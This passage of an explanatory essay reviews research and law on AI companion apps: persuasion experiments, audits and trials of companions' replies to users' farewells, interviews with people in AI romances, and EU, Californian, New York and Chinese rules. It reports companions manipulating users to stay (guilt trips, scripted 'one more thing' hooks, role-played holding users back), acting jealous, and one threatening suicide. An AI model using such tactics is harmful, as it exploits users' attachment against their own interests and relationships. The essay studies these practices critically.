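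People tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting it. Another language model counted the cues. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

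An auditor therefore couldn't judge how much influence an AI companion had by counting the manipulative phrases in its transcripts. The studies also show that a chatbot can change minds without access to anyone's voice or heartbeat, so emotion reading would have to add to persuasiveness that is already considerable.

### Whether tailoring helps

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it tailors its messages to the individual. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found only small gains from personalisation, and that the amount of factual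 information in the replies mattered much more. Akbulut and colleagues, who summarise both papers, suggest that the findings may conflict partly because researchers define and carry out personalisation differently.

The measured benefit of tailoring probably also depends on the message used for comparison, because a mediocre message is easier to improve on than the one that works best for people in general. According to Wei and colleagues, the sceptical studies found that tailoring added little over strong generic prompts. Emotion reading would likewise have to improve on the replies that already do best in a company's tests. On this evidence, critics shouldn't assume that more information about Lena would by itself make a companion far more persuasive.

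But knowing a person's profile is different from knowing her mood. Lena's energy changes between Monday and Friday much more than her personality does. A profile might help a companion choose what to say to her, and a mood reading might help it choose when. Whether she slept well probably has little effect on her view of a tax policy, but it might strongly affect whether she goes out at seven o'clock. A companion also couldn't keep her on the sofa by supplying more facts, which is how a political chatbot wins votes. The studies of political persuasion therefore don't rule out a larger effect from emotion reading on everyday choices, but they don't provide evidence of one either.

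Emotional language doesn't seem to guarantee success either. Wei and colleagues cite two studies in which chatbots discussed giving to charity. Changing the chatbots' emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their decisions to donate. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found no clear overall link between emotional appeals and changes of mind, either in their own small sample or in 750 earlier debates. In a separate analysis of their data, however, emotional appeals were more common in the conversations of people whose beliefs shifted a lot. Those appeals may have worked on some people and not others, or the persuader may have used them more with people who were already being persuaded.

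### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. He reasons that if listeners were easy to exploit, evolution would have favored those who stopped listening. In his view, people therefore check what they hear against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. He argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and do best when they tell people what they already want to hear. He also argues that people don't simply catch the emotions others display, and that they learn to discount displays from someone who has proved unreliable.

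Some of the evidence on chatbots fits this view. Moore and colleagues asked people to report their beliefs after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed substantially early on and then partly reverted. Appeals to guilt and fear worked poorly in the policy conversations, which also fits, since exaggerated appeals may put people on their guard. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study found the chatbot's points valid but kept the same opinion because it was already so strong.

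Mercier's view allows for chatbots that persuade. He thinks people respond to good arguments, especially in conversation, where they can raise objections and hear the answers. That could explain much of the success of Gemini 3 Pro, which could answer questions that a printed card couldn't. To the extent that it does, the model was persuading people, perhaps without manipulating them.

His case is less reassuring about companions, because much of it concerns messages that people with fairly obvious motives aim at large audiences. Lena can judge a companion by how its past advice turned out, but it can build a good record on small matters and then use that record to mislead her on a larger one, like Gorin's man who gives a friend sound advice for two months before telling a planned lie. She also can't check whether it shares her interests if she doesn't know what the company measures. People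 have more reason to be careful when a mistake would do them more harm. An evening on the sofa does Lena very little harm, so she has little reason to examine why the companion suggested it, even if a hundred such evenings would end a friendship.

### From one argument to months of company

These experiments mostly involve one short session with an unfamiliar chatbot, usually about an opinion. Lena has talked to hers for months, and its influence would show mainly in what she does. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate its influence on her.

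Lasting influence could be weaker than they suggest. An effect that appears within minutes may be gone the next day. The drift back in Moore and colleagues' conversations is a hint of this, although their paper also cites earlier work in which the effects of talking to an AI lasted for weeks. Lena may also learn the companion's habits. She may feel understood the first time it says she sounds worn out, but by the twentieth time she may think it always says that. People in the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots similarly lost much of their early enthusiasm.

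It could also be stronger. A debating chatbot has to change a view that its opponent has chosen to defend, whereas a companion often only has to sway a decision that was already close. Participants in Moore and colleagues' study also discussed their own real choices, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 shifted their views on these too. A companion has many more chances to influence such choices, may have earned the user's affection, and can wait for an evening when she is tired.

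Even a very small effect could add up across many users. Suppose that Lena would stay in on 20 of 100 evenings when she had plans, and that reading her mood lets the companion raise this to 23. Neither she nor Ana would be likely to notice the three lost evenings out, but a million users like her would lose three million. An experiment with 24 people and a few conversations each would have almost no chance of detecting the change.

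The experiments on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye come closer to Lena's situation because they measure whether people leave, but testing the effect of emotion reading would require another comparison. Researchers could randomly assign willing users to a companion that receives their own voice or body signals, another user's signals, or none, and give all the companions the same instructions. Over several months, they could compare how often each group cancelled plans and ask users the morning after each cancellation whether they were glad they had cancelled. If users whose companions received their own signals cancelled more often than those whose companions received someone else's, access to their own signals would be the reason. Their answers the next morning would help show whether the companion had used that access for their good.

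## What companion apps do to keep users, and how users fare

When Lena tells her companion that she is going out to see Ana, she signals clearly that the session is about to end. A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has a reason to keep her there. Researchers can test how apps respond at this moment by saying goodbye to them hundreds of times and recording the replies. It is harder to find out whether months with a companion leave people lonelier or better off. Several trials have followed people for a week or a month, though, and interviews with long-term users cover some of what the trials miss.

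### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots and found that they usually don't. Farewell phrases appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% from an earlier experiment. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and at some very long lengths, more than half of the conversations included one. The people who say goodbye therefore tend to be the most engaged users.

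The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers separately judged whether each reply used any of six manipulative tactics. They found such tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish.

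The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of each conversation. The audit therefore measures how the apps reply to a typical goodbye, not how often real users receive these replies.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, but even if we exclude every reply that used this tactic, 246 of the 1,000 farewells to the five apps (about a quarter) drew a manipulative reply. Companions also implied that they would suffer (21% of manipulative replies), pressed the user with questions (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%)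 or carried on as though nobody had said goodbye (3%). These shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The companions did this after only four exchanges, so they can't have learned it from the individual user. They also didn't need to detect anyone's mood, since the goodbye was enough to trigger it. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had asked for the behaviour or it had emerged in training. On Character.AI, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may have come from those users. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps.

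### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by asking 1,161 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then had to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five lines from the audit. After that, people could close the chat or continue for up to ten minutes.

The first three columns of figures below come from this experiment. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which other people read a similar reply from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

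| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 45.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 | 73.8 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 | 47.9 |
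| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 70.0 |

All five lines kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper reports that they increased engagement by up to 14 times, measured in messages rather than time. People who were promised "one more thing" sent an average of 3.60 messages after their farewell, compared with 0.23 in the control group. That is nearly 16 times as many, or an increase of 14.7 times the control group's average. They also stayed about six times as long, 98 seconds instead of 16. These multiples are large partly because the control group sent hardly any messages. The difference was three or four messages and 82 seconds.

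Participants also reported how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of "one more thing" on all three measures. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people sending quick, angry replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect.

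The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the user said goodbye. About three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One user, whose companion had just role-played grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

If people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, it would be hard to call the delay manipulation. Curiosity is less clear-cut, because people are often glad that a friend stopped them at the door to tell them something. But a friend who says "one more thing" usually has something to say. Jessie's line was scripted, and the model presumably generated something to tell the user only when the user asked what it was. On the trickery account, that would make the line manipulative even if the user liked the answer.

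Of the five messages, "Please don't leave, I need you!" is the closest to Reply C, "I'll be alone all evening if you go". It kept people for the shortest time, and guilt played no measurable part in the result. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little, since people seldom feel they owe much to someone they met 15 minutes ago. Lena has known her companion for months, so guilt may affect her more.

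Another experiment, with 1,160 people, varied how long they chatted before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" tactic worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so at least one tactic doesn't depend on an established bond. But ten extra minutes are too few to show whether attachment makes a guilt trip more effective.

### What the tactics cost the company

The experiment with the invented app partly supports the idea that customers will solve this problem by leaving apps that treat them badly. Among its 1,137 participants, the clinging and forceful lines made people more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued.

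Participants rated "One more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did the company no measurable harm of this kind. "You're leaving already?" did little harm, raising only people's sense that the company could be legally liable, from 58.0 to 65.8 out of 100. Pressure from customers may therefore discourage the crudest lines but not the most effective one, and even the crude lines survive in the audited apps. These participants were judging an app they had never used, so their answers may not predict what an attached user would do.

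The experiments also leave out two important comparisons. First, the researchers told people when to say goodbye, so nobody had a real reason to leave, such as Ana waiting at a restaurant. Someone who is late might ignore Jessie, while a long-term user might stay for an hour. Second, the experiments didn't compare the apps with human friends, who often take several minutes to say goodbye and may well say "Already?" at the end of an evening. Researchers could record how friends respond to the same farewells, how long they delay each other, and whether the person leaving minds. We know that many companion apps use lines that delay people without pleasing them, but we don't yet know whether they do this more than friends do.

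### Sixteen romances

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a 2026 study by Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker, drew on interviews with 16 people in seven countries who had much longer experience of companions. All had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, and thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had relationships with companions on apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

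Many of the companions tried to make the relationship more intense. One took a user to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed to her. Another kept asking a woman whether she really loved him, and wouldn't accept her assurances. When a student told his companion he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then asked what was worrying it. Like Reply D, the companion's reply began with the user's tiredness, but it turned the conversation to a fear the companion expressed.

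Other companions acted jealous or made threats. One woman's companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. Another woman's companion blocked her whenever they quarrelled, and making up used so many of her free messages that she had to pay for more. When a third participant tried to leave a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself. She said this had frightened her out of trying another AI relationship.

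Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. Applying the definition requires a judgement about what the user's interests are, but despite the word "deceptive", nobody has to hold a false belief. It also doesn't require intent, so it could cover a reply that emerged from product testing. The companion whose quarrel with a user led to a paywall fits well, because the company gained from her wish to repair the relationship, at her expense.

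The suicide threat is a less certain example. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill, possessive figure from a book, and the threat drove the woman away from AI relationships. The paper often describes companions as designed to keep users, but its evidence is what users saw, not developers' instructions or test results. The researchers recruited participants on social media and let them choose which excerpts to share, so the study is good evidence that such things happen but doesn't show how often.

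In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), most of the same 16 people thought the relationships had been good for them overall. One woman took her medication more regularly because her companion encouraged her to. Between therapy appointments, an autistic man used his companion to calm down, which took about 20 minutes. Another woman said her companion's pep talks had given her the confidence to make friends at college.

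Some of the others lost control over how much time they spent. One skipped classes to chat, and another compared the difficulty of staying away from her companion to taking drugs. A woman with a boyfriend said she had become less interested in talking to him. Seven participants had broken up with their companions, and five later went back. But some stopped easily once their exams were over or they had recovered from a breakup with a human partner.

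A companion could also both help and harm the same person. One woman said her companion had taught her to pause before lashing out in anger, but she also felt that constant validation had made her worse at comforting other people. A man stopped taking anxiety medication and left therapy after his companion helped him with stress. He considered this a success, but Chen and Hiniker are more worried, because patients should usually make such decisions with their therapists.

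Sometimes the user pursued the companion instead. One woman told her DeepSeek companion that she loved it, and for three or four days it turned her down and said she should love someone in the real world. This restriction was meant to protect her, but she told the companion that being refused was hurting her, and it eventually agreed to be her partner.

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied a much larger group, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, by using language models to classify 1,506 of its top posts. Many posters said their lives were better for having an AI partner, often because they were less lonely, and few reported harm. Many of the relationships had started by accident, when people were using a chatbot for something practical. However, happy stories are probably more likely to reach the top of a supportive community, and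 people who left in distress may no longer post there. A second language model's classifications also matched the first's only moderately well.

### Relief from loneliness

People who feel less lonely after talking to an AI might have felt better anyway. Experiments can account for this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to something else. An earlier paper by De Freitas and other colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), describes two such experiments.

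In the first, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. It fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with the stranger. It fell by 3.1 points with YouTube, which could have been chance, and rose by 4.9 points for those who did nothing. Each group had only 37 to 58 people because the researchers excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly over a confusing comprehension question. But the results held up when they added those people back in.

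A chat with a stranger from the same recruitment website is a modest standard of comparison, and Ana would probably do better. But many lonely people have no one like Ana who is free at that moment. Their realistic alternative may be YouTube or nothing, and the chatbot did better than doing nothing.

The second experiment lasted a week. One group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the chatbot, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards. Their ratings after each session were also lower than the control group's, and clearly lower on four of the seven days.

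Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it did so in the control group too, so the decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. The chatbot did provide relief after each conversation, which is a real benefit for someone who is miserable that evening. This finding doesn't show whether people who get such relief every evening become less likely to phone a friend.

The chatbot in the week-long experiment also differed from many commercial ones. The researchers built it and tuned it to be caring but not too enthusiastic. It did check on people who fell silent for two minutes, for instance by asking if they were still there, but the researchers had no subscriptions to sell. A commercial app could give the same relief and then undo it by making the user feel guilty for leaving.

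### A month of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial for MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

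For a given amount of daily use, people who talked to either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The expressive voice was linked to the largest reduction in dependence, the opposite of what we would expect if emotional expressiveness made people dependent. But people spent more time with it, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

This is some evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument, but an automated classifier found empathy in more of the text version's messages (47%) than in those of the expressive voice (43%) or the neutral one (29%). Typing also led people to reveal more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who can't hear a voice may imagine whatever voice and personality suit them best.

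People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and spending less time with other people than those who talked less, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on these measures. The advantages of the voices also faded at high levels of use. But people chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. Someone having a bad month may both see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more.

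A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the main questions the researchers registered before the trial. These concern the effects of voice and topic, which the researchers could assign. The findings on heavy use are better treated as a reason to run a new trial that assigns people to different amounts of use.

Across all the conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell why. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible explanations. Most participants were far from dependent, with an average dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

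Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of chatbots that sought or avoided a relationship gives a clearer answer about one feature of companions. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the trial, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much people's scores vary.

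Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots differed by 0.00 standard deviations in their effect on users' emotional health (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in their effect on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These results rule out a large average effect in either direction. People felt a little better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this boost shrank over the month.

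The topic made more difference than the chatbot's manner. People who talked about personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, a gap of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation with the AI, those who discussed politics for a month were doing better, and those who discussed their feelings were doing about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit, rather than causing direct harm. But they didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is less reliable.

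Fang and colleagues also found that personal topics left people slightly lonelier than topics they chose themselves. But both trials told people what to talk about. Being told to discuss their feelings every day may do little for people who are content, whereas Lena might turn to her companion on the one evening when she needs to talk.

### Attachment and addiction

Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed called their relationships an addiction. Kirk and colleagues looked for one possible sign of this, which is that people want something more while liking it less. They used sadness when conversations ended to measure wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was to measure liking. They then sorted participants by how the two had changed over the month:

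| Pattern over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose, but wanting did not | 13.8% |
| Wanting rose, but liking fell | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the last pattern as a signal that dependency is forming. They estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations are also about emotional topics, a combination typical of companion apps, they estimate one more person for every 11.

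This is concerning, but it is far from enough to diagnose addiction. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. A person can be sorry to leave a job they have stopped enjoying without being addicted to it. Participants were also asked to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so their continued use isn't evidence of compulsion.

Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour. At the end, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did, about twice the rate among people who had talked to it only once. Saying goodbye suggests some attachment, or at least politeness, but it doesn't show that people were unable to stop using the chatbot.

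Kirk and colleagues also point out differences from addiction. People with severe addictions continue with something that is harming them, but the trial found no harm to health on average. Larger doses of a drug also usually produce more dependence, but in the trial a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot produced the strongest attachment, and the most intense version put people off. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was closest to the moderate version.

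They think a better comparison may be heavy phone use, which takes up time that people could spend sleeping or seeing friends. The evidence is mixed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. But in the three-week trial of agreeable chatbots, people spent just as much time with others. A companion could keep Lena from seeing Ana without making her addicted, or Lena could be very attached to it and still go out.

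### Averages and vulnerable people

An average effect close to zero can hide serious effects on a few people. Suppose that a companion makes 2 in every 100 users worse by half a standard deviation, a noticeable decline, and has no effect on the other 98. The average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A similar improvement in 2 of every 100 users would also fall within that margin. Trials of the general population therefore can't show whether a companion is dangerous or unusually valuable for a small group.

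The trials also took place in safer conditions than ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout, and none of the month-long trials used apps like PolyBuzz or Talkie, where more than half of farewells got a manipulative reply. So we have evidence about what some companion apps do and about how people fare with other chatbots, but very little about how the companion apps' tactics affect people over several months.

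Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoided their own emotions, were more likely to become lonely over the month. Those who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent on the chatbot at the end. These comparisons were exploratory, so these characteristics may not have caused the results. Among people who were already dependent after the first week, those who used the expressive voice were less dependent at the end than those who used text, so not all the findings suggest that vulnerable people need a colder chatbot.

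In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute crisis.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in some cases had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had done something they recognised as contrary to their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases.

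Among conversations that already carried some risk, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This fits the critics' claim that attachment lowers people's guard. But people in trouble may be more likely to become attached, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Users had usually asked for the validation or the script, so many of these cases look more like an adviser agreeing too readily with someone in a bad state than like Reply C, where the companion applies the pressure.

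The figures also depend on the judgement of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly lenient test when there are only four levels, from none to severe. The researchers could count harm only if it showed up in the same conversation, so they may have missed cases where someone sent the message, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude.

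Vulnerable people may also have the most to gain. A cautious company might want to protect the autistic man who calmed himself between therapy appointments and the woman who took her medication more regularly from emotional attachment. Whatever harm it prevented elsewhere, a rule that stopped companies from offering comfort would take that help away from them. They would keep it under a rule that only barred apps from threatening suicide when a user tries to leave.

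Asking users whether they are happy with a companion won't reliably identify those it has harmed. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the people who had acted on distorted beliefs didn't regret it. They still held those beliefs, and some thanked Claude for its help.

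## How laws and developers draw the line

People who don't realise that an AI companion has harmed them are unlikely to complain, so their protection depends largely on rules that companies must follow whether or not anyone complains. The European Union bans manipulative AI, but only when it causes significant harm or is likely to. California and New York mainly require notices and precautions against suicide, while China also regulates how companies design companions. Some developers have set themselves stricter standards, but these are voluntary.

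### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause harm or in ways that are reasonably likely to. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

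The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how regulators should apply these conditions. The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, and they aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Reply C, "I'll be alone all evening if you go", could count as a manipulative technique. The Commission includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip can still fall under the ban. Reply D, "Stay a bit, you sound worn out", could count too, although nobody at the company wrote it. The Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they win good feedback, whatever its provider intended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban doesn't require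 intent. Incidental manipulative behaviour is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions. The company behind Lena's companion would have trouble using this exception, because its tests favoured Reply D for its effect on users like her.

Regulators would then have to show that the reply distorted people's behaviour. They can consider its effect on the average member of a targeted group or, if the manipulation is closely tailored, on a particular person. The company's test results might show that more users with plans stayed in after Reply D than after other replies. But some of them may have stayed in because they needed the rest, so regulators would also need evidence that the reply impaired their judgement. In the Commission's view, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. This would help regulators, because Lena doesn't know how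 the company selects replies.

Both complaints would probably fail the harm condition, since missing one evening with Ana isn't a significant harm. The Commission considers how severe and lasting a harm is, how it builds up, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A companion that gradually cut Lena off from her friends and left her depressed might therefore qualify. But the effect on each individual has to be significant, so a company could probably take three evenings from each of a million users without violating the ban.

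Two of the Commission's examples involve AI companions. In one, an app uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission treats this as the kind of psychological harm the ban covers. In the other, a companion uses affective computing to be more appealing and keep users more engaged, but it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so it is legal under Article 5. The two apps could have nearly the same design. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, so it offers little protection against process harm alone.

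The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets a lower threshold than the AI Act. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's commercial decisions, even if they don't cause significant harm. If the companion made Lena feel guilty about cancelling her subscription, the directive might help her more than the AI Act would.

### Vulnerable users and emotion recognition in the EU

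Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that imitates human emotions with children, encourages unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they keep using it. Loneliness doesn't qualify as a vulnerability because anyone can experience it, so a lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban in Article 5(1)(a).

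The Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a way of typing. A companion that infers sadness only from the content of a user's messages falls outside this definition. So does software that only detects tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The rules would apply to Lena's companion because it inferred an emotion, feeling low, from her voice. But a company that labelled the same signal "tired" might argue that the rules don't apply.

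Employers and educational institutions may not use emotion recognition on staff or students, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that make AI companions may use it, but the Act classes it as high-risk, so they have duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties aren't yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

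The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a pop-up before a computer game telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to give reasons, though data protection law requires companies to disclose why they process personal data. The notice could therefore tell Lena that her companion listens for sadness, but not that it is more likely to ask her to stay when she sounds sad.

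Such a notice could still affect whether the company is manipulating Lena in the Commission's sense. The Commission treats a system as persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge in order to support them. It treats an advertiser as manipulating people if the advertiser secretly infers their emotions in order to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Reply D resembles the advertiser's method, except that the company gains Lena's time instead of her money. With a notice, the company could say that it no longer reads her emotions secretly, even if it kept using the same reply for the same purpose.

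Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders because users may become attached to them. It also warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing messages they see too often.

### California, New York and China

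The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A company must disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests companies may want to disclose this anyway, because the law doesn't explain how to apply that test.

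Companies must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

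Neither Reply C nor Reply D would break this law if Lena knows she is talking to an AI. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for a California Assembly committee, might have covered both. It required reminders every three hours for all users and included a clause on encouraging greater engagement, usage or response rates. Legislators limited the required reminders to users known to be minors and dropped the engagement clause. That clause would have addressed the company's aim directly, but it might also have applied to a language tutor that encourages pupils to practise every day.

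New York's companion law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Unlike California's reminders, these also go to adults. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't restrict guilt trips or what a company tests for, so Lena would get more notices in New York but no more protection from either reply.

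China has gone further in regulating design. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Users' emotional dependence was one of the reasons; Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists it among the risks that had become more prominent as these services grew. A December 2025 draft would have barred companies from designing services to be addictive or to replace social contact. It also proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

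Article 10 of the final measures sets a design requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* says that Article 19 requires companies to give users a convenient way to exit. Companies that don't comply are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

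A rule about exits is more relevant to Reply C than a notice is, but much depends on how regulators interpret it, because a companion could provide a working exit button and still plead with users not to press it. A rule against designing for dependence could cover Reply D, but regulators would need to see what the company had tested for, since the reply looks harmless on its own.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

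A broader law might protect people from manipulation in general. Sunstein, who objects to manipulation because it harms both autonomy and welfare, has proposed a right not to be manipulated. One objection is that a law this vague would also cover ordinary warmth and salesmanship. A shop assistant who tells a customer that a coat suits her is trying to influence her through her feelings, and so is a friend who tells her the party won't be the same without her.

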